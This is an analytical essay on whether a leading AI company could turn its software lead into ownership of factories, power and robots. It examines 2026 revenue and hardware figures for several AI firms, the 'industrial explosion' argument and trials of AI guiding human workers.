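# Turning an AI Lead into Industrial and Economic Power: What a Firm Would Need Beyond Software

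## What would have to be converted, and into what

Several AI companies are trying to build software that does every kind of intellectual work better than human experts. Such software could design a turbine, plan a factory or negotiate a lease, but it could not pour concrete or smelt copper, and its owner would still have few factories, power plants or robots. Converting an AI lead into industrial power means using the software to acquire those things. The firm would use it to earn money, direct existing workers and plants, and eventually build machines that build more machines. No firm has done this, and people who study the question disagree about whether any could, but a company that did might come to rival the country it operates in.

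A company that has trained a powerful AI model can run millions of copies of it at once, but one that has perfected a humanoid robot needs years to manufacture millions of them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, therefore argues that rapid growth in physical production would start later than rapid growth in AI capability and would be slower at first. It also roughly estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years.

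A firm could not avoid the problem by staying with software, because software alone would run out of profitable uses. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a world in which everyone has a hundred digital PhDs checking every small decision. One more AI chip then earns less than it costs to make, and growth from intelligence alone stops. Robots would restart growth by doing the physical work that the digital experts can only plan. The article cites the American car industry as a precedent for changing production quickly. It turned its factories over to military aircraft soon after the Second World War broke out. The precedent is only partly useful to an AI firm, because the car makers already had buildings, presses and trained workers when the orders changed.

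### The basic terms

A cognitive lead is a period in which one firm's AI does intellectual work clearly better or more cheaply than anyone else's. Excellent software gives no lead if every competitor also has it. An accountant with the only computer in town has a small lead of this kind, and can do everybody's books at half the usual price until the other accountants buy computers too.

Physical capital means produced things that people use to make more things, such as factories, machines, power plants and buildings. A baker's oven is physical capital, but the loaves and the money in the bakery's account are not. A firm's host state is the country where it mainly operates and whose laws it mainly operates under. A fishing company that keeps its boats, licences and head office in Iceland has Iceland as its host state, even if it sells all its fish abroad. The United States is the host state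 of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers.

Lead time is the delay between ordering a plant or machine and getting useful output from it. If a family orders a kitchen in March, receives the cupboards in May and cooks its first meal there in July, the lead time is four months. Forethought puts the current time for building a new factory at one to two years, and expects that compressing this into weeks would raise costs steeply.

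Doubling time is how long a stock, such as robots or factories, takes to become twice as large. A stock S with doubling time d grows to S × 2^(t/d) after time t, so ten doublings multiply it about a thousandfold. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take sixty years, but with a doubling time of one year it would take ten. People who disagree slightly about doubling time will therefore disagree greatly about where a firm would stand after a decade.

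Technological diffusion is the spread of a leader's techniques to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) cites Japan and China, which grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting existing techniques. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, which made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Buyers of chips or robots can also learn how they work by taking them apart.

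Forethought expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, arguing that a company is better coordinated and can refuse any trade that would help others catch up. This seems optimistic, because the firm has to sell something to pay for its physical capital, and customers can learn from what they buy.

### Three levels of success

An AI company "taking over" an economy could mean any of three outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

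The host state depends on the firm when its ministries, hospitals, banks or armed forces could not work for long without the firm's systems. A firm can create this dependence with almost no factories. In Forethought's sketch of a company that tries to outgrow the world, the company pursues it early, lobbying officials and making the government overreliant on its services while it fights antitrust cases in court. Dependence gives a firm bargaining power but not command, since the state keeps its courts, police and territory, and the firm in turn needs permits, power lines and enforceable contracts. Electricity companies and payment networks have long been in roughly this position, and governments regulate them.

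The firm outproduces the host state when it produces more than the rest of the country combined. Economists measure a firm's contribution to national output by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. Revenue is a poor guide to how close a firm has come, because an AI firm that pays much of its revenue to the owners of chips and buildings adds far less value than its sales suggest.

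One party can also receive most of the income from new industry while another controls it. Forethought considers a case in which American companies' AI systems instruct workers in Germany on how to build robots with German machines. An AI company without competitors could charge enough to keep most of the gains, but competition between several might leave most of them with the German manufacturers. In both cases the new robots would be in Germany, which could tax them, inspect them or forbid their export.

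The firm outproduces the rest of the world when it accounts for more than half of world output. Even a monopoly on advanced AI would not be enough, because intellectual work needs machines and materials to act on. Forethought therefore also requires the firm to hold more than half of the world's physical capital. It estimates the existing stock at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so the firm would have to grow its own. How long this takes depends mainly on how quickly its capital doubles.

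These outcomes are easy to confuse with a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined that term in 2014 as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's reference page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage needed depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Military superiority is the obvious route. Forethought is interested in economic growth as another route, because a country could outgrow the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

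Economic output and domination are still distinct. A firm with 60 per cent of world production could face nuclear-armed states that refuse to obey, and one that produces little might gain a decisive advantage through a new weapon. Forethought deliberately excludes military intervention, so its conclusions concern what growth would permit if nobody used force. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the narrower term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that followers cannot catch up.

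### Where AI firms stand in late 2026

AI firms have become very good at earning revenue from software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI having dramatically accelerated progress. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

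Other companies own most of the hardware this business runs on. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The two figures cover different periods because the leases run for years, but they show that the firm gets its capacity mainly by leasing. Including purchase commitments and later deals, the total is about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

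Renting computing capacity lets a firm grow without waiting for a data centre to be built, but it can be expensive. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements, and to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme.

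OpenAI is in a similar position. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus, more than five times that capacity, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

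Ownership of AI chips is concentrated in a different set of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google and Meta also run leading AI laboratories, which can use their parent companies' chips.

xAI was the clearest exception among the specialist developers. Before the rocket maker SpaceX bought it, xAI owned most of the computing capacity it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Any judgement of how far a firm has got should therefore consider whether it stands alone or belongs to a company that already builds things. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to own some of their hardware. That would make them owners of data centres, but they would still be far from making chips,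 turbines or machine tools.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that the company would focus its robotics programme on data centres, and called self-replicating data centres "within grasp" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). About two weeks later, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers onto other teams as its general-purpose models began to run robots. The reorganisation suggests that OpenAI now regards controlling robots as a job for its main models, but it does not give the company any more robots or factories.

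### The question and the order of the steps

Whether a firm can convert its cognitive lead into industrial and economic power depends on how long the lead times and doublings take together, compared with how long the cognitive lead lasts and how long others need to act.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's first plants take two years to produce anything, and that its stock of machines must then double three times, with each doubling taking a year. The conversion takes five years. If rivals match the firm's software after eighteen months, it spends the remaining three and a half years as one strong industrial company among several. The firm keeps what it has bought by then, so its software lead has to last only until its physical position no longer depends on it. Forethought calls the problem a "race against time" for this reason. Governments can refuse a permit or take over a plant without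 matching the software, and they may act in the first year or not at all. Whether the lead lasts long enough also depends on the level of success sought, since a firm could make its host state dependent on it long before it outproduced anyone.

The puzzle rests on the disputed premise that software would race ahead while the physical world stayed much as it is. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One expects AI research to speed itself up over three to twelve months, after which a single company might have ten or a hundred times the intellectual power of today's whole scientific community, in a world that otherwise looks familiar. The other expects software, technology and industry to accelerate together over five to twenty years. If the second camp is right, the gap between software and factories stays narrower, and rivals have more time to keep up. Most economists doubt that growth will explode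 at all. Forethought judged it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, but raised the odds somewhat in an added note because it had come to expect more capable software than it first assumed.

The conversion breaks down into these steps:

1. The firm turns its software into money, and the money into ownership of companies, land and equipment.
2. It directs existing workers and factories. AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work on the detailed instructions of AI systems, needs no new kind of machine.
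3. It secures chips, by contract or by building a fab, a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers.
4. It finds the electricity to run them.
5. It obtains robots that can do the physical work, and produces them in large numbers.
6. It gets the materials, machine tools and parts that it cannot make for itself.
7. Its machines make and run more machines without human labour. Fast, compounding growth of this kind is what Forethought calls an industrial explosion.
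8. Its output grows large enough to weigh against that of a state.

The order follows what each step needs. Money comes first because everything else costs money, and existing workers come early because they are already available. Chips need power, and robots need both chips and power. A robot factory that waits six months for imported bearings can grow only as fast as its supplier delivers them. A firm could work on several steps at once, for example by ordering generators the day it signs for chips, and wait only for the longer lead time. Delays add up when one step has to finish before the next can begin.

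## Turning software into money and ownership

The simplest way to earn money from a cognitive lead is to sell access to the models. Customers pay a subscription, or pay by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes), and work out the uses for themselves. Such sales can grow very fast. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers each worth more than $100,000 a year when it filed to go public in October 2026, up from 950 in September 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

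A firm could also sell finished work, such as a company's accounts or the drawings for a bridge, and charge by the job. The tokens used to draft a contract may cost a few dollars, while a client would pay a lawyer thousands for it, so selling the finished contract leaves more room for profit than selling the tokens. But the firm would also have to answer for mistakes, obtain the licences that lawyers and engineers need, and compete with customers who had been buying its tokens.

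If the firm used its AI to trade or invent on its own account, it would have no AI customers who could learn from the product or bargain over its price. Trading is quick, but large orders move prices against the trader, which limits how much a firm can make from each good prediction. Inventions may be worth more but usually take longer, because a new drug needs trials and a new battery needs a factory. The firm could get paid sooner by licensing the battery to an existing manufacturer, but it would then be teaching that manufacturer how to make the battery.

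### Revenue, spending and funding in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's was about $17 billion, but the two figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts what customers pay its cloud partners for Claude, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains.

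The two firms' combined sales were running at about $108 billion a year. The US federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so a year of sales at that rate would cover less than six days of federal spending. American businesses invest around $4 trillion a year in buildings, equipment and software. Planned American capital spending for 2026 includes more than $800 billion for AI alone, according to *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026).

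Most of the revenue is not available for buying factories. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in. Anthropic did better in the first half of the year. Tully calculates that it had about $3.45 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue left after running costs and capital spending.

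Investors supply AI developers with far more money than customers do. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its November share sale, which brought in another $81.3 billion. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any listing until 2027. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its offering in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

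SpaceX also shows how much more cash a firm needs if it owns its hardware. Its AI business made capital investments of $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for the offering. That is more than nine dollars per dollar of sales. Anthropic, which rents its hardware, invested about three cents per dollar of sales in the first half of the year.

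### Would the leader collect the wages of office workers?

The first firm to build software that could do all office work might hope to collect the wages employers now pay for that work. Graylin, a technology executive and investor who studies the economics of AI at Stanford, estimates those wages at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. He says many heads of AI companies and their investors privately expect a windfall of this size, but he does not believe it will materialize.

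Graylin's public evidence is the SpaceX prospectus, which estimates the company's total addressable market, the maximum revenue open to it, at $28.5 trillion. This includes $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", or software for businesses. Graylin points out that the world market for software and information technology is only $5–6 trillion, and infers that the rest is the wages of replaced workers.

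This inference is probably wrong. *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, traces the $22.7 trillion to a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, which SpaceX lists among its sources. That report estimates the size of the entire digital economy, including online shopping, card payments and telephone networks. If the newsletter is right, the figure apparently includes China and Russia, which SpaceX says it left out. The figure is a very loose measure of what anyone could sell, and weak evidence of whether SpaceX expects to collect wages.

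The windfall can be tested without SpaceX's number. A firm's yearly revenue from replacing office work is roughly

R = W × s × p

where W is the wage bill, s is the share of the work that the firm's systems do, and p is the price it charges as a fraction of the wages replaced. To collect the whole bill, the firm would need s and p both equal to one. But an employer that had to pay the full wage for software would save nothing by switching. With s at 30 per cent and p at 10 per cent, both chosen for illustration, revenue would be $270 billion a year in the United States and $900 billion worldwide.

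Competition pushes p down. Graylin reports that in spring 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model was not as good, but many tasks do not need the best one. Graylin also notes that Chinese open models took six of the top ten places on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. People who use such a service are unusually willing to switch, so the ranking probably exaggerates how easily a large company would leave its supplier. Despite much cheaper alternatives, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, according to Tully.

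A lead in quality can also be brief. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45 per cent over the third quarter, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this partly to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to others. OpenAI recovered over the same months with new models and aggressive price cuts.

All this evidence comes from a market where several firms sell similar products. A firm whose AI was far better than any other could charge more, or stop selling access and do the work itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Graylin's argument is therefore strong if the lead is small, but much weaker if it is large and lasting.

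Customers would keep part of the gain in either case. Graylin and two colleagues studied 51 successful uses of AI in companies and found that 77 per cent of the hardest problems concerned matters such as poor data and the redesign of work, not the technology. Where the AI worked alone and passed only difficult cases to people, the median productivity gain was 71 per cent. Graylin argues that this gain went to the companies using the AI and not to its developers. The study supports this only indirectly, because it measured productivity and not how buyer and seller divided the money. But a company that has spent two years reorganising its work around AI can often replace the model more easily than a competitor can copy the reorganisation.

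Countries may differ in the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft estimate that puts the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among the heaviest users of generative AI and the United States twenty-fourth. Buyers have to use AI to get most of the gains from it, although use is not itself income.

The wage bill would also shrink as AI replaced the work. If the price of a legal opinion fell by 90% and clients bought five times as many, total spending would halve. Dismissed workers would also spend less, and each employer that automates bears only a small part of that loss, according to *The AI Layoff Trap*, an economic model by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas that Graylin cites. New kinds of work could offset some of this, since demand for cheap analysis may be very large.

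Finally, a firm cannot sell more work than its computers can do. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing. At that ratio, a firm would need about $4.3 trillion of computing a year to bring in as much as American office workers are paid in wages. SpaceX's prospectus puts the world's total data-centre investment needs through 2030 at $7 trillion. Better models and chips would improve the ratio, but the firm would still have to obtain the chips.

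The full windfall is therefore implausible, at least while rivals exist. But a firm that collected only 3 per cent of the world's office wages would still be enormously rich. That share is the $900 billion in the example above, more than all planned American AI investment in 2026.

### Buying, contracting, building and taking stakes

Buying a company is the quickest way to get working factories with staff, permits and suppliers. A friendly purchase of a small private company can take a few months. Very large purchases often take a year or more, because shareholders, competition authorities and sometimes defence or foreign-investment officials have to approve them. In January 2000, the internet provider AOL agreed to buy the much larger media company Time Warner with its own highly valued shares. Regulators took a year to clear the deal, and AOL's value collapsed afterwards.

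AI firms could try the same thing. Anthropic's offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, more than Walmart or Samsung, so new shares equal to a tenth of the company would be worth $150 billion. Its founders also hold a special share that lets them keep control, so paying in stock would dilute their wealth more than their power. SpaceX has an option to buy the coding-tool company Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX stock. Factory owners can still insist on cash, hold out for a higher price or refuse to sell, and buying an existing factory doesn't increase the number of factories in the world.

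A firm can sign long supply contracts within weeks or months and avoid most merger reviews, but delivery depends on what the supplier has in stock or under construction. Suppliers can refuse to give the firm priority, serve it exclusively or share their designs, and they usually want a commitment in return for any of these. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, 70 per cent of which the company cannot cancel, even if its customers leave. The supplier keeps the building and can rent it to somebody else when the contract ends.

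A firm that borrows and builds gets exactly the plant it wants, but it needs land, construction permits, a power connection and lenders who will accept the risk. SpaceX opened the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days by using the shell of an old factory. The company says the industry benchmark for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site is about two years. This suggests that a firm in a hurry should look for existing buildings, although few will suit something as specialised as a chip factory.

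Anthropic has begun to combine renting and owning. In some cases it will buy the chips and equip a data centre that another company operates. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic would own most of the value without running the building. Outsiders could follow the change in Anthropic's accounts, where capital spending should rise steeply from its earlier level of $482 million per half-year.

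Taking a stake in a supplier is useful when the firm cannot buy the whole company. A small purchase can close in weeks and often needs little approval, while a larger one may face the same reviews as a merger. The supplier can sell the shares and still refuse a board seat, voting rights or first claim on its output. Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23 per cent of the Dutch company ASML in 2012, largely to speed up development of a new generation of chip-making machines. They received almost no voting power, and chips from those machines did not reach mass production until about 2018.

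### Why money does not shorten a queue

Suppose the world's manufacturers can deliver 100 large turbines a year and have sold all of them for the next three years. A firm that wants 50 next year can pay earlier customers to give up their places. This raises the price and leaves somebody else's power station without a turbine, but manufacturers still deliver only 100 that year. The firm could pay for a new turbine factory, but that would take time to build and would need castings and skilled welders, which are also scarce. Better software might find a design that uses machines already in stock, which is probably the best way for an AI lead to save time at this stage.

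Buying on a large scale also makes the firm's later purchases more expensive. Shareholders of a target company usually demand well above the market price, and owners of similar companies ask for more once they know a rich buyer is looking. Graylin argues that each dollar an AI company spends on computing already raises the cost for its competitors. Some of the money goes directly to a rival. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, according to capefearadvisors, and SpaceX can use the income to develop its own models.

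### What a yearly sum would buy

To give a sense of scale, the table uses round prices of $25 billion for an advanced fab, $2.5 billion for a gigawatt of gas-fired generation and $5 billion for a factory that makes 300,000 cars a year. Each column is calculated as if the firm spent the whole sum on that one item.

| Yearly sum | Advanced fabs | Gas-fired power | Car factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 billion (Anthropic's spare cash in early 2026, at a yearly rate) | 0.3 | 2.8 gigawatts | 1.4 |
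| $100 billion | 4 | 40 gigawatts | 20 |
| $900 billion (3 per cent of the world's office wages) | 36 | 360 gigawatts | 180 |

With $100 billion a year, a firm could start building two fabs, ten gigawatts of power plants and five car factories each year. Little of this capacity would produce anything in the year the firm paid for it. Each year's five car factories would eventually add about 1.5 million vehicles to annual production, perhaps a seventh of what America makes now. The firm would be a large industrial company, but still a small part of a large economy.

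The power plants would be just large enough for the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI has leased. Building and equipping such a campus would cost another $300–400 billion, based on the usual range of $30–40 billion per gigawatt given by capefearadvisors. A firm that keeps expanding its AI could easily spend all its money on computing and have none left for other industry.

The last row is unrealistic for a different reason. The world's turbine makers could not deliver anything close to 360 gigawatts in a year, so most of the money would sit in deposits or drive up prices.

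### Signs that the money is running out

Circular financing can make demand look stronger than it is. A cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that then agrees to rent $10 billion of its computers. The cloud company reports new sales and a more valuable stake, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Graylin reports that gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60 per cent of Amazon's and Alphabet's income in the first quarter of 2026. Such deals do not make the whole boom circular, since AI developers also have billions in sales to ordinary businesses. An outsider can judge how much a developer depends on circular financing by checking how much of its computing bill those sales alone could cover.

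A firm comes under debt strain when its fixed payments grow faster than its sales. Anthropic has about $441 billion in payments it cannot cancel. That equals six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, although the payments fall due over many years. For SpaceX, capefearadvisors estimates that winning even 5–10 per cent of most of its claimed markets would take $850–900 billion of investment by 2030, against $200–275 billion of available funding. SpaceX has not promised to win that much of those markets and could slow down. Otherwise, it would need to borrow heavily or sell many more shares, and both would be expensive after a fall in its share price.

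Falling prices are harder to interpret. The rent for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, fell from about $8 an hour in early 2023 to $3.33 in late 2025. That helps a firm that rents chips and hurts one that bought them when rents were highest. The price of AI work of a given quality has fallen much faster, by more than a factor of ten per year, according to Graylin. A firm can withstand this as long as customers buy enough extra work to make up for the lower price.

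Revenue per dollar spent on computing may be the most useful single figure. Anthropic's rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If it fell below a dollar while the firm's commitments kept growing, investors would be paying for the computers as well as for any factories.

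## Directing existing workers and factories

A firm with enough money could order new factories, which would take years to build, but it could also make better use of existing ones. Using AI to direct human workers requires no new robots, so it is probably the quickest way to turn better software into more goods.

An AI could guide a worker assembling pumps through a headset with a camera and a microphone. It would compare the video with the assembly plan, explain which bolt to tighten next and warn the worker if they picked up the wrong gasket. Recordings from the whole factory would also show where it loses time, so the AI could suggest moving a bench or rescheduling a delivery. Forethought expects AI to coordinate large projects in a similar way, by tracking what many people are doing and changing the plan as they go.

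### The tenfold estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate that using AI to direct existing workers and factories could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect more productive workers to double output, better-run organisations to triple it, and more people in manual jobs to double it again. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 12, which they round to about 10.

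A tenfold rise would equal roughly a century of ordinary growth, since it is a little more than three doublings and countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. It would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The estimate is for a whole economy, and a single firm would get the gain only in the plants it directed.

The factor for better workers comes from studies of people doing the same job in the same firm. A worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best of 700, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could bring most people close to that level, and perhaps beyond it. Some of the gap comes from knowledge that an AI could pass on, but some comes from strength, dexterity and motivation. Fast workers on an assembly line also have to wait for slower ones.

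The factor could also be too low. David Manheim objected in a comment that the note assumes productivity is normally distributed, when the best workers may be many times better than the average. Elsewhere Forethought cites a study in which workers three standard deviations above average are 25 times as productive as the median, though gaps that large seem unlikely in bricklaying.

The closest measured evidence on AI directing workers comes from customer support. Agents who received real-time suggestions from an AI resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour, and the least skilled gained up to 35 per cent, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The data are from 2020–21 and today's models are far better, but even the least skilled agents fell far short of doubling their output.

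To estimate the gains from better-run organisations, Davidson and Hadshar compare the average firm with a firm two standard deviations above it, which is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They don't use a firm further above the average because AI could do little about old equipment at first. But productive firms may also have newer machines, better locations or more valuable products, which a competitor could not get from advice.

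Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of advice alone on Indian textile plants in *Does Management Matter?* They gave randomly chosen plants free help from a consulting company and compared them with plants that received only a diagnosis of their problems. The trial covered 28 plants in 17 firms. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received help had opened more plants. Defects fell by about a third and inventory by a sixth, but output rose by only 9.4 per cent, according to Innovation Growth Lab. An AI might give better advice than the consultants did, but it would have to work with the same looms. A threefold gain from better management therefore looks very optimistic, since even these mills, which had a lot to fix, improved far less than that.

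Davidson and Hadshar cite no study for the last factor. They assume that AI would make office work much less valuable and that large numbers of office workers would move to manual jobs. Twice as many workers would not produce twice as much with the same machines, however. Economists often describe output as

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where K is physical capital, L is labour and A is how productively a firm or economy uses them. Doubling L alone raises output by a factor of about 1.6. The real figure would be higher in a plant that could add a night shift, and close to one in a plant that already runs day and night.

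Multiplying the factors is justified only if they are independent, and the first two probably overlap. Well-run firms are productive partly because they hire, train and direct their workers well, so the difference between firms already includes some of the difference between workers. The table shows how much this overlap matters.

| Calculation | Better workers | Better-run firms | More manual workers | Rise in output |
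|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's factors | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| With no new machines | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| With no new machines, and worker gains counted only within firms | – | 3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| With the gains measured in customer support and Indian mills | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The last row is too pessimistic for a firm with a real cognitive lead, since it is based on an early AI tool and human consultants. A twofold to fivefold rise seems more reasonable to expect than a tenfold one. Even a doubling would be extraordinary, because it would come mostly from factories that already exist.

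### Can an AI guide someone's hands?

The Indian consultants advised managers. Guiding physical work is a different problem, and early trials have had mixed results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots. They worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. In the chatbot group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the chatbot group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74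 to 2.62.

This was much less than forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 27 per cent of the chatbot group and 12 per cent of the other would finish, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Evidently, high scores on written questions did not reliably predict how much a model could help a beginner in the lab. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work.

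The chatbots could not watch the participants, who had to know what to ask and which photographs to upload. A system that follows the work continuously may do much better. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called APEX, built for a cleanroom where researchers make tiny devices on silicon wafers. The user wears a headset that sends video to several AI agents. One identifies the tools in view, another works out which step the user has reached, and a third looks for mistakes and displays the next instruction.

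In one test the user set an etching machine to 100 watts for 10 seconds, and APEX warned that the procedure required 50 watts for 30 seconds. It recognised four kinds of serious error with 96 per cent accuracy on average. Beginners using APEX worked as productively as a typical experienced user, while those with only a manual often failed to finish. But beginners in a cleanroom normally learn from a colleague, so the comparison with a manual overstates how useful APEX would be in a laboratory with good teachers. Its main advantage may be that it can teach many people at once.

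Results from other wearable devices are more modest. In one assembly trial described in the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), workers looked at parts to select them for a robot to fetch. This cut selection time from 47.5 to 39.0 seconds, but the workers may not have finished the whole assembly any sooner. Factories are also harder to work in than laboratories. According to another survey, *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a useful system has to cope with gloves, noise, oil, weak networks, interruptions and out-of-date instructions.

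Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Claude could help people with little robotics experience make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Eight employees split into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without, and each team had a day. The Claude team completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. It also once sent its robot towards the other team's table, because it had told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the table was less than five metres away. The sample was tiny, and the participants used Claude every day, so working without it may have slowed the second team more than usual.

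In the follow-up, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a researcher only connecting the laptop and approving commands. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. It still could not make the robot bring back the ball, which people had managed with a hand controller after some practice. In less than a year, the AI had stopped needing help with the code, but people were still better at making constant small corrections to a moving object. AI-directed labour would use people for that kind of work.

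### From one plant to a whole industry

A trial at one plant cannot show what would happen if every plant tried to make the same improvements. A single mill can buy more cotton without affecting the price. If all mills double production, they need twice as much cotton, and they may have to cut their prices to sell the cloth. The industry would also have to train new supervisors, because its factories cannot all hire good ones from each other.

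Gains may also fade. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisited the Indian firms nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received help were still better managed than the others, but they had dropped about half of the new practices, often because managers had left or directors had too little time. An AI might prevent some of the losses caused by managers leaving, but busy directors could still ignore its advice.

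Short trials can also underestimate AI. Participants in the biology trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody redesigned the laboratory around the models. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first put them in buildings laid out for steam engines.

### Contract manufacturers or owned plants

A firm could hire contract manufacturers, which make goods to other companies' designs, as Foxconn does for Apple. They already have workers, permits and suppliers, so they could start making a fairly simple product within months. But the manufacturer decides whether to allow cameras on its factory floor, and can use what it learns to serve its next customer.

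In its own plants, the firm could install the system everywhere and keep the recordings, which would be valuable because APEX gets much of its practical knowledge from recordings of experts at work. However, the firm would first have to buy the plants and would then be responsible for thousands of employees. As a compromise, it could put its own machines in a contractor's building, as Apple has done.

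The Indian follow-up gives some support for owning factories, because many of the better practices had spread between plants of the same firm but few had spread from one firm to another. This also suggests that competitors might copy a directed factory more slowly than the firm feared, though software is easier to sell or steal than a manager's habits.

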